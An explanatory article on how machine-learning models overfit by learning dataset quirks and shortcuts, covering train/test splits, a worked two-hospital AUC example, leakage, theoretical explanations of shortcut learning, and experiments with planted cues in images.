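# How high-performing research models overfit to their datasets, and how the overfitting is detected

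## How a model can pass its test by learning the dataset

A statistical or machine-learning model overfits when it reproduces its training data closely but predicts new data poorly. A model is a function with adjustable parameters. Each training example pairs an input (a chest X-ray, a protein sequence, a paragraph of text) with a label (such as whether the X-ray shows pneumonia), and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the labels. A model with enough parameters can memorize the examples one by one, so matching their labels is little evidence that it will predict new data well. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and score the model on those.

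Testing a model on held-back examples works well for detecting memorising, but much less well when the model predicts labels from features peculiar to the dataset, such as which hospital took a scan. The held-back examples come from the same dataset and have the same features, so the score stays high. The problem usually appears only when someone tests the model on data from elsewhere.

### Training, validation and test sets

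Researchers usually divide a dataset at random into three parts. The training set determines the model's parameters. The validation set, sometimes called the tuning set, is for choices the training algorithm does not make, such as how large the model should be or when to stop training. The test set, or hold-out, should be used only to measure the finished model.

Researchers keep the test set out of all earlier choices because a model can score well on it by luck. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares choosing a prediction rule to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot. If enough poor archers shoot, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by accident. Similarly, a researcher who tries many models on one test set and reports the best score may have picked a model that was merely lucky. The blog post *train test split*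 (2025) describes a simulation in which each run compared 24 settings of one model on the same 100 test examples. Over 600 runs, the best score overstated true accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The problem may be milder on real benchmarks. According to the post, Ben Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Scores fell on the new test set, but the models that had led on the old one still led.

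The meaning of a test score depends on where the examples come from. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the standard assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same probability distribution, P (they are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). The training error is the model's average error on the training examples, and the generalisation error is its expected error over everything that P could produce. Nobody can observe the generalisation error, but it can be estimated from n fresh examples from P. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that the uncertainty of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. With 1,000 test examples, the measured accuracy is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy with at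 least 95% probability.

The guarantee covers only P. Testing on a hundred times as many scans from the same hospital would measure accuracy there to within half a point, but would give no information about accuracy at the hospital across town. An in-distribution test uses examples from the same process as the training data, usually a random hold-out. Data lie outside the training distribution when they come from a different process, such as another hospital, device, period, author or family of molecules. An example's source is the site, device, person, publisher or dataset it comes from.

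### Fitting noise and learning a quirk

Textbook overfitting, as IEEE's *Overfitting* defines it, occurs when a model fits sampling noise, measurement error and accidental structure in the training sample as if they were signal, and then does badly on new data from the same distribution.

The purest case is a dataset with no signal. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports an experiment that replaced the labels on a set of images with random ones. Neural networks still reached zero training error, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On the test set they did no better than chance, because random labels in one sample have no bearing on the labels in another. A random hold-out therefore exposes this failure completely. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the same networks have low training error and low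 test error when trained on the true labels, so a close fit to the training data is not in itself a fault.

A dataset quirk is a pattern that holds in one dataset because of how people collected, labelled or assembled it, and may not hold elsewhere. Unlike noise, it recurs in every random portion of the data, so a model that has learned the quirk will predict the held-out labels too, which raises its test score.

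In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small three-layer network on a toy dataset to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on the in-distribution test, which had the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), so a test on pictures with the same arrangement can't show which rule the network learned.

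In pure cases the scores follow this pattern:

| What the model has learned | Training set | Random hold-out | Data without the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the training sample | high | chance | chance |
| A dataset quirk | high | high | chance |
| The intended pattern | high | high | high |

Real models usually learn some mixture, and their scores fall in between. The terminology is also unsettled. According to *train test split*, Recht uses "adaptive overfitting" for cases where researchers have consulted the test set too often, and "contextual overfitting" for cases where new data differ in some way from the training data. Learning a quirk is a form of contextual overfitting.

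### Two hospitals: the arithmetic

Suppose a research group pools chest scans from two hospitals. Hospital A contributes 1,000 scans, of which 400 (40%) show pneumonia. Hospital B contributes 1,000, of which 50 (5%) show it. The group trains a model that learns only to recognise which hospital a scan came from, perhaps from the scanner's contrast or a marker in the corner of the image. It gives every scan from A a score of 0.40 and every scan from B a score of 0.05.

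Medical studies often report performance as the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) defines the AUC as the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Equal scores count as half a success. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

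The pooled data contain 450 scans with pneumonia and 1,550 without, which makes 450 × 1,550 = 697,500 pairs of one positive and one negative scan. They divide as follows:

| Positive scan from | Negative scan from | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 400 × 950 = 380,000 | 1 | 380,000 |
| A | A | 400 × 600 = 240,000 | ½ | 120,000 |
| B | B | 50 × 950 = 47,500 | ½ | 23,750 |
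| B | A | 50 × 600 = 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All | All | 697,500 | | 523,750 |

The pooled AUC is 523,750 / 697,500 = 0.751. Within each of hospitals A and B, all scans have the same score, so every pair ties and the AUC is exactly 0.5. At a third hospital, C, the model may also give all scans one score, which again makes the AUC 0.5. Or some of C's scans may resemble A's and others B's for reasons unrelated to disease. Correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs then cancel on average, so the AUC is still 0.5 on average.

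A random hold-out does not reveal the problem. If the group sets aside a fifth of the scans, the test set will hold about 200 from each hospital, with about 80 cases of pneumonia from A and 10 from B. The same calculation gives 20,950 / 27,900, or 0.751 again. Keeping all of a patient's scans on one side of the split does not help, because the test patients still come from the same two hospitals.

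Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, derived the formula for any number of sources. Let source k have P_k positive and N_k negative examples, and let P and N be the totals. A predictor that knows only the source, and scores each example by the share of positives there, has

AUC = [ Σ P_j N_k (over pairs in which source j has the higher share of positives) + ½ Σ P_j N_k (over pairs with equal shares, including each source with itself) ] / (P N).

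With two hospitals, the AUC from sorting by hospital alone is 0.5 plus half the difference between A's share of all positives and A's share of all negatives. Here that is 0.5 + (400/450 − 600/1,550)/2 = 0.751. If both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the two shares would be equal and the AUC would be 0.5. The further the rates diverge, the more a model can gain from the hospital alone. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports an AUC of 0.861 from sorting real radiographs by hospital system.

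Polak and colleagues applied the formula to five collections of speech recordings used in depression detection research, with 590 speakers in three languages. The share of speakers with depression ranged from 11% to 52%, and predicting depression from the collection alone yields an AUC of 0.697. Models given the recordings scored between 0.629 and 0.725 in cross-validation, which splits the data repeatedly so that each part serves once as the test set. No speaker appeared in both the training and test sets of any split. On a collection left out of training, the same kinds of model scored between 0.434 and 0.475.

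Polak and colleagues tested how much of this gap came from the unequal rates by removing speakers until 19% of the speakers in every collection had depression. For one method of representing speech, the gap shrank from 0.206 to 0.023, with an interval from −0.067 to 0.115. Removing about as many speakers while keeping the rates the same barely changed the gap. A high value from the formula shows that the source carries information about the label, but it doesn't measure how much a particular model uses that information, so subtracting the value from a model's score doesn't give the model's real skill.

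Most models will use some information from the lungs as well as the hospital. Suppose the AUC within each hospital is 0.70, and the model still ranks every scan from A above every scan from B. The 287,500 pairs within hospitals now contribute an average of 0.70 each instead of 0.5, and the pooled AUC rises to (380,000 + 201,250) / 697,500 = 0.833, which makes a mediocre detector look good. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the general rule that the overall AUC is an average of the within-group and cross-group AUCs, each weighted by its share of the pairs.

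One remedy is to compute the AUC within each hospital and average the results, weighting each hospital by its share of the cases. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) calls this the centre-adjusted AUC. It is 0.5 for the model that uses only the hospital and 0.70 for the mixed one. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026), which compares rankings within and across people, finds that neither measure is right for every use. If one radiologist works through a single queue of scans from A and B, the pneumonia rate at each hospital can legitimately help decide which scan to read first. But the adjusted AUC is the relevant figure for a claim that the model detects pneumonia in an image.

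### Shortcuts and leakage

The model in the example follows a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a quirk of the dataset. The rule works on data that share the quirk and fails where the quirk is absent or reversed. The hospital is a confounder, a variable linked to both the input and the label, which lets a model predict the label without the intended signal. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) note that many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the shortcut feature, such as the marker on the scan. They recommend keeping the word for the common cause, such as the hospital.

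Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations created by sampling from correlations that exist in the world. If only the pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature, sampling has created the correlation between the signature and the birds. The correlation between waterbirds and water exists in the world, because waterbirds appear more often on water. It becomes a problem when the task is to identify the bird by its own characteristics and the dataset has few waterbirds on land. Which features are relevant depends on the task and can't be determined from the images.

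Researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) lists three definitions: a feature that gives high accuracy on i.i.d. data but fails when the distribution changes, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. Only the first translates directly into a test on other data. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes it precise by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, but not in deployment, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks. A predictor that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut.

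Leakage is information available in training or evaluation that would not be available in real use, and it inflates measured performance. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) describes it as information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types and cites a model that predicted hypertension partly from a patient's use of drugs that treat it. That information would not exist for a new patient with no diagnosis.

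Leakage is a problem with how a model is evaluated, and a shortcut is a problem with what it has learned, so a study can have either or both. A researcher who selects input variables using the whole dataset, including the test examples, may end up with a sensible rule and a score that is too high, which is leakage without a shortcut. A model that identifies cows by the grass around them has learned a shortcut without leakage, because it uses information available in the photograph itself, but it fails when the cow stands on a beach. The hypertension model is a case of both, as are the phrases that give away the outcome in the tribunal texts of *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026). The work of Zech and colleagues has been given both labels. Kapoor and Narayanan classify it as leakage because the test scans did not represent the hospitals about which one would want to make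 a claim, while Geirhos and colleagues present it as a shortcut because the model had learned to identify the hospital.

### Three ways a split fails to be clean

In a clean split, the test examples would share only the pattern of interest with the training examples. Splits fall short of this when related examples end up in both sets, when the same confounder is present throughout the dataset, or when nobody knows what the training data were.

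Whether related examples end up in both the training and test sets depends on the unit that the researcher divides. If a dataset has ten images of each patient and each image is assigned at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing, about 89% of the patients will have images in both sets, and a model can score well by recognising the patient. The same problem arises with proteins from one family and, as *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) describes, with packets from one connection in studies of encrypted network traffic. Splitting data by individual example remains common in some fields. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of waste sorting from images, of which 20 divided the data by image without any grouping, 9 did not describe the split, and none kept all pictures of one physical object together. Studies can measure how much related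 examples add to a score by using a similarity-aware split, which keeps closely related examples on the same side of the train-test boundary. Studies of data with links in time or space do the same for neighbouring observations.

No split of a dataset can reveal a confounder that runs through all of it. If every scan with pneumonia came from one machine and every healthy scan from another, no split could separate the disease from the machine. Studies therefore either use other sources or change what the model receives. External validation tests a finished model on data from a source that contributed nothing to its training. A leave-one-source-out test trains on all sources but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each source. It helps only if the confounder differs between sources. A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only a part of the input that should not be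 enough for the task, such as the border of a scan without the lungs. If it succeeds anyway, the dataset contains a quirk that helps predict the answer. Other experiments plant a known quirk in the data and check whether a model learns it.

Unknown training data are mainly a problem for large language models, which developers train on vast collections of text from the internet. Even an evaluator who writes a test set carefully may be unable to check whether it was in the model's training data. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed better than a stronger one, so that even the ranking of models becomes doubtful. Contamination is the presence of test items, or material giving their answers, in a model's training data. Researchers test for it by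 looking for traces of the test items in the model's behaviour, or by comparing its scores on old items with its scores on items written after its training ended.

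## Theory: why training favours shortcuts and in-distribution accuracy does not reveal them

In the example of the two hospitals, even the best possible predictor for the pooled scans would use the hospital, so it is no surprise that a trained model does too. But models also learn shortcuts that add no information. In Waterbirds, a set of pictures used to study shortcuts, the bird alone determines whether the correct label is "waterbird" or "landbird", so a model could reach perfect accuracy without using the background. About 95% of the birds appear against a matching background of water or land, and networks trained on these pictures depend heavily on it. Most of the theory is meant to explain this harder case.

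### Simple features and available features

One explanation is that training favours simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie on one side of zero and all negative examples on the other, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

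They then built images that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with a car and the other paired 1 with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to predict the label. To test which half the trained networks used, the researchers replaced one half at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digit reduced accuracy to chance, while replacing the photograph made almost no difference. In synthetic data, the networks used only the simplest feature even when it allowed at most 95% accuracy and the more complex features allowed 100%. The bias towards simplicity can therefore lower accuracy on the training distribution as well as on other distributions.

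Counting the pieces of a boundary leaves out other properties that make a feature easy to use, such as its size in an image. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). To vary the two separately, they generated examples from a core feature and a shortcut feature. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matched it at most that often. They wrote both features into an input of 100 numbers and multiplied the shortcut by an amplification factor, which made it larger but no more informative. They compared how much each trained model relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically optimal classifier did.

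When the two features were equally predictive, the networks depended more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they depended more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in linear models.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off mathematically for very wide two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times that of the other.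 The derivation, which assumes very little variation within each class and approximates the network's behaviour with a simpler function, gives the direction of the bias but not its practical size.

The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network (ResNet-18) on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on its colour, even if that colour was less predictive than the square's. On the Waterbirds dataset, they kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and made the background increasingly predictive. Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than an optimal classifier's would, and it recovered when they shrank the background or removed its colour.

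Availability also depends on the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, with separate weights for every position in the picture, and it learned the position of the stars and moons. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, could not have taken that shortcut.

### Why training picks up available features first

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which reduces the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. Each step changes every weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would reduce the loss. A weight that multiplies a large input has a large effect on the loss, so it changes quickly.

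*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that makes the effect easy to calculate. The label y is +1 or −1, and each input consists of 300 numbers. One of them, the shortcut, is 10z, where z equals y in 90% of the training examples and −y in the rest. Another is y itself, so it always predicts the label correctly. The remaining 298 are random noise. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

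If all weights start at zero, each one initially grows in proportion to the average product of its input and the label. That average is 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 for the shortcut and 1 for the perfect feature, so the shortcut's weight grows 8 times as fast. The shortcut's input is also 10 times as large, so its contribution to the output grows 80 times as fast.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar condition for a simplified model of wide networks. Early in training, the network learns the shortcut faster than the core feature if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and 2α − 1 is the shortcut's correlation with the label. The network can therefore learn a strong enough shortcut faster even if the shortcut is less correlated with the label than the core feature is.

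Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, describe the process with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how a training step on one example changes the output for another. In very wide networks trained on squared error, the remaining error splits into separate patterns. Each shrinks over time t as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that pattern. If the shortcut's eigenvalue is ten times that of the intended feature, the shortcut's error falls to about a thousandth of its starting value in the time the intended feature's error takes to halve. In the linear networks that Lim and colleagues analyse, features shared by many examples have larger eigenvalues, so training favours a quirk found in most of a dataset.

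### How a shortcut survives alongside a perfect feature

This head start can do lasting harm because further training does not always replace the shortcut with the better feature. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples from their dataset and tested it on data in which z matched the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on the test. The training loss was about 10⁻⁹ by then, so stopping training too early does not explain the low test accuracy.

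The explanation depends on the loss function. Cross-entropy, also called log-loss, gives each example a loss of log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is the label times the model's output, so it is positive when the prediction is correct and grows as the output moves further towards the correct side. The shortcut survives for the following reasons:

1. The loss keeps falling as margins grow and never reaches zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps changing the weights after the model has classified every training example correctly.
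2. When some linear rule can classify all the examples correctly, the weights converge in direction to the max-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.
3. The shortcut produces large margins with small weights. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives a margin of 1 on each of the roughly 900 examples where it is right. The perfect feature needs a weight of 1, which adds a hundred times as much to the sum of squares.
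4. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on the other 100 or so examples, but the model can memorise these from their noise. Weights that match the noise in these examples raise their margins in proportion to the number of noise inputs. The side effects on the other examples mostly cancel, and grow only with the square root of that number.
5. If there are few enough exceptions, the shortcut plus memorised noise needs smaller weights than any rule that depends more on the perfect feature. Training therefore converges to the shortcut.

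Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut if fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, there are enough inputs relative to the exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. Their experiment had about 100 exceptions in 1,000 examples, which is roughly the limit set by the first condition. The result does not require the model to have more weights than training examples, a condition that other researchers had proposed as a cause of shortcut learning.

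The trained model was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it disagreed. The shortcut agreed in only a tenth of the test data, so overall accuracy was 36%. On a random hold-out, where it would agree in nine-tenths of examples, the model would score about 84%, which could pass for a good result if nobody knew that a perfect feature was available.

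As a remedy, Puli and colleagues proposed losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise. This pushes all examples towards the same margin. In their dataset, a rule can give every example the same margin only if it uses the perfect feature alone. These losses also reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks.

Lim and colleagues argue that the pursuit of large margins is not the whole cause. They analyse a linear network trained with squared error on clustered examples. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from zero, the weight on each cluster's direction has size π/(σ² + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. With σ² = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With no variance, both get a weight of 1. Variation within clusters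 is therefore enough to favour the majority's features. A strong penalty on large outputs leads to the same solution.

The two results are compatible. The perfect feature in Puli's dataset is always exactly +1 or −1, so a model trained on squared error would find it too. Real features, such as a bird's shape, vary a lot, so controlling margins may not be enough. Hermann and colleagues assumed very little variation in their theory, which may be why they found no bias in linear networks.

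Lim and colleagues also measured availability in ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and found that it was higher for the shortcut labels than for the true ones. However, they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result supports the theory but does not show that measuring availability could identify an unknown shortcut in advance.

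### Whether longer training removes the shortcut

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a case where the intended rule is more complex than the shortcut. The label is +1 if two inputs differ and −1 if they match, so neither input is informative alone. A third input, the shortcut, equals the label except in a share λ of the examples. A two-layer ReLU network is trained with mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using a fresh random batch of examples at each step.

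The shortcut's influence grows exponentially almost from the start. The intended feature's influence also grows, but from a much smaller initial gradient. Once the shortcut gives most examples a large margin, those examples contribute little to learning, because an example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. If examples that contradict the shortcut are rare enough, accuracy approaches 0% on them and 100% on the rest, even when the model has enough data to learn the intended rule if the shortcut were absent.

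The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, the network eventually classified both groups correctly, though some of its units still encoded the shortcut. In a simplified calculation for one unit, the intended feature then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. This rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. Longer training can therefore help, but the model may need far more of it than researchers would normally use.

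The training method may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* concludes that computing each training step from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, whereas the randomness of mini-batches favours core features. But LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof uses mini-batches, so their randomness does not protect against shortcuts when exceptions are very rare.

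### Equal scores from different models

Researchers usually choose between models by held-out accuracy, but this doesn't work when several models tie. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. In one experiment, 50 ResNet-50 image networks that differed only in their random starting point scored 75.9% on ImageNet, give or take 0.11 percentage points. Their accuracies on corrupted versions of the images varied much more.

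An epidemic model, another of the paper's examples, shows how such ties arise. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Suppose one fitted model has daily rates of 0.50 and 0.25, and another has 0.35 and 0.10. Both imply growth of 0.25 a day, so held-out data from the early weeks cannot show which is right. But in the standard model of an epidemic without intervention, about 15% of people are infected at the peak with the first pair of rates, and about 36% with the second.

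In the two-hospital example, choosing the model with the best held-out score makes the shortcut more likely. In an underspecified problem, several models tie on that score, and while some of them may work well outside the training distribution, the score does not show which ones. This is true even if accuracy inside and outside the training distribution rises together across a wider range of models.

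Standard learning theory does not favour the intended rule over a shortcut that fits the training data equally well. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a bound on the error of the shortest rule that fits all n training examples. If the rule takes b bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on the same distribution is at most (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.72% for an intended rule of 100 bits and 0.38% for a shortcut of 50 bits that also fits the data. A learner that picks the shortest rule will choose the shortcut and have the stronger guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover data from other distributions.

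Yang and colleagues apply this to language models that write out their steps when solving nested problems. If an inner step's result happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, a model can learn to copy that result instead of finishing the calculation.

### A model that adopts a shortcut may still pass

A model that has learned a shortcut fails on only some new data. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) works out when it fails, using a model with two inputs. The label Y, the intended feature Z and the shortcut S are each +1 or −1. Z's correlation with the label, γ, is the same everywhere, while S's correlation with the label, ρ, varies between "families" of data, which could be hospitals. Because the two labels are equally common, Z matches the label with probability (1 + γ)/2 and S matches it with probability (1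 + ρ)/2. The errors of Z and S are independent.

Li's theorem applies to logistic regression (a linear model trained on log-loss) with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. If the shortcut's average training correlation exceeds γ, the trained model always predicts S. On a test family where the shortcut's correlation is ρ_test, the model's error rate exceeds that of the intended rule, which always predicts Z, by (γ − ρ_test)/2. The model therefore does worse than the intended rule if ρ_test is below γ, and worse than chance if ρ_test is below 0.

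In Li's main example, γ is 0.55 and the average training correlation of the shortcut is 0.80. The intended rule is therefore right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training. The model has to choose only when Z and S disagree. In the training data, S alone is right in 0.90 × 0.225 = 20.25% of examples and Z alone in 0.10 × 0.775 = 7.75%. Following S is thus correct in 72% of disagreements, and the model learns to do so every time. Li then tests the same learned rule on two families:

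| Data | Shortcut's correlation with the label | Accuracy of the learned shortcut rule | Accuracy of the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | 0.80 | 90% | 77.5% |
| Similar test family | 0.70 | 85% | 77.5% |
| Reversed test family | −0.30 | 35% | 77.5% |

The shortcut would score higher than the intended rule on both a random hold-out and the similar family. A model that has learned only the shortcut can therefore perform well on data from one new source. In a family with a correlation of 0.30, the shortcut would be right 65% of the time, which is better than chance but worse than the intended rule.

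More data from the same families only makes a learner more likely to choose the shortcut. If the learner picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer errors on 600 training examples, Li's bound gives at least a 99% chance that it picks the shortcut.

Li also shows that a model can put some weight on a shortcut without making any errors. If Z is always right (γ = 1) and the shortcut S has a positive but imperfect training correlation, logistic regression with a ridge penalty gives S a positive weight, but always a smaller one than Z's, so S never changes a prediction in any family. Puli's model failed despite a perfect feature because, unlike Li's, it had a shortcut ten times as large as that feature and noise inputs it could use to memorise the exceptions.

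### What the theorems leave unmeasured

These results show what happens when a dataset meets certain conditions, but not how often real datasets meet them. To apply Li's thresholds to chest scans, a researcher would need to know which shortcut to look for, how well the intended signs of disease predict the label, and how the shortcut relates to disease at hospitals that haven't supplied data yet. Real inputs also contain many related features, while Li's model has only two, with independent errors. Waterbirds and CelebA don't show how common the problem is either, because researchers use them for their known shortcuts. Estimating that requires testing real models on real data.

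## Experiments with planted quirks, and tools that search for them

Before testing models on natural data, researchers can create the conditions that the theorems assume. They add a cue linked to the label to the training data and train a model, then measure how far accuracy falls when they remove the cue from the test data or make it point to the wrong label. Since nothing else changed, the fall shows how much the model relied on the cue.

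Reversing a cue tests a model's reliance on it more directly than removing it does. When the cue is removed, a model that has learned only the cue must guess, but its accuracy may also fall because it has never seen an input without the cue. When the cue points to a wrong label, researchers can count how often the model chooses that label, which separates reliance on the cue from ordinary confusion.

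### Visible cues

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted two kinds of cue in four image datasets: a white patch of 4×4 pixels whose position depended on the class, and a change in the brightness of one region. They tested each network on images with and without the cue. For the white patch, accuracy was nearly perfect when the patch was present and much lower when it was absent.

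The gap was smallest for convolutional networks, larger for fully connected ones, and largest for vision transformers with positional encodings. A vision transformer cuts an image into tiles and learns which tiles to combine. The encodings give it the position of each tile, which was the cue in this case. Higher learning rates also widened the gap. The paper's abstract describes transformers without positional encodings as especially prone to shortcuts, but in its results their gap is close to that of convolutional networks.

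This ranking does not hold for every cue. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, drew handwritten digits in textures that matched the digit, then tested networks on digits with the wrong texture. A small convolutional network got 3% of them right, while a small attention-based network similar to a transformer got 48%. On simple shapes with textures, both kinds of network scored below 6%.

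Park and colleagues also varied how reliable the cue was. They laid a texture over photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and set the probability p that the texture matched the class. With K classes, the texture then carries

I = log₂K + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(K − 1)]

bits of information about the label. This is zero when the texture matches no more often than chance and log₂K when it always matches. For each value of p, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the outputs of seven fixed image representations, most of them from pretrained networks. The averages were:

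| Training images with matching texture | Information in the texture | Accuracy, in-distribution test | Accuracy, conflicting texture | Predictions that follow a conflicting texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 bits | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 0.13 bits | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

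The in-distribution score rises to 100% while the classifier gets worse at recognising objects. Most of the decline occurs as the share of training images whose texture matches their class goes from 75% to 100%, which removes the exceptions that would penalise relying on texture. Degrading the training images did not help as long as texture still predicted the class perfectly, and accuracy on images with conflicting textures was then only 5.6%.

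Networks trained from scratch on the same images relied more on the texture. With a 75% match, they followed a conflicting texture 74.7% of the time and recognised the object only 8.8% of the time. Networks trained with uninformative textures recognised the object 30.5% of the time, but this fell to 4.7% after one further pass through training data in which the texture strongly predicted the class, and to zero after 48 passes. A model that passes a test with a planted cue can therefore still learn the shortcut when retrained on other data.

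### Traces that people cannot see

A cue can be invisible. Many image systems start with an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that the similarity between two images' lists depends partly on the camera model or JPEG compression, as well as on what the images show.

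To find out why, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, assigned one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They recompressed a chosen share of each class's training images with its assigned setting and the rest with random settings. As the share rose, the JPEG setting became easier to predict from the network's output. Weak links between setting and class did not noticeably reduce accuracy on the original test images, but strong ones did. Accuracy rose instead on test images recompressed by the same rule as the training images. The networks also encoded more information about resizing, camera make and aperture, although the researchers had not linked any of these to the classes.

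Camera settings correlate with content in natural collections too. Among about 40 million captioned web images with camera data, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues drew three subsets of 6.4 million images and measured the association between camera settings and topic with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.255 in a random subset, and they selected images for the other two to make it 0.166 and 0.396. They then gave each trained encoder a photograph and had it find another of the same thing taken with a different type of camera. When the association in the training images was stronger, the result depended more on which cameras were used for the wrong answers.

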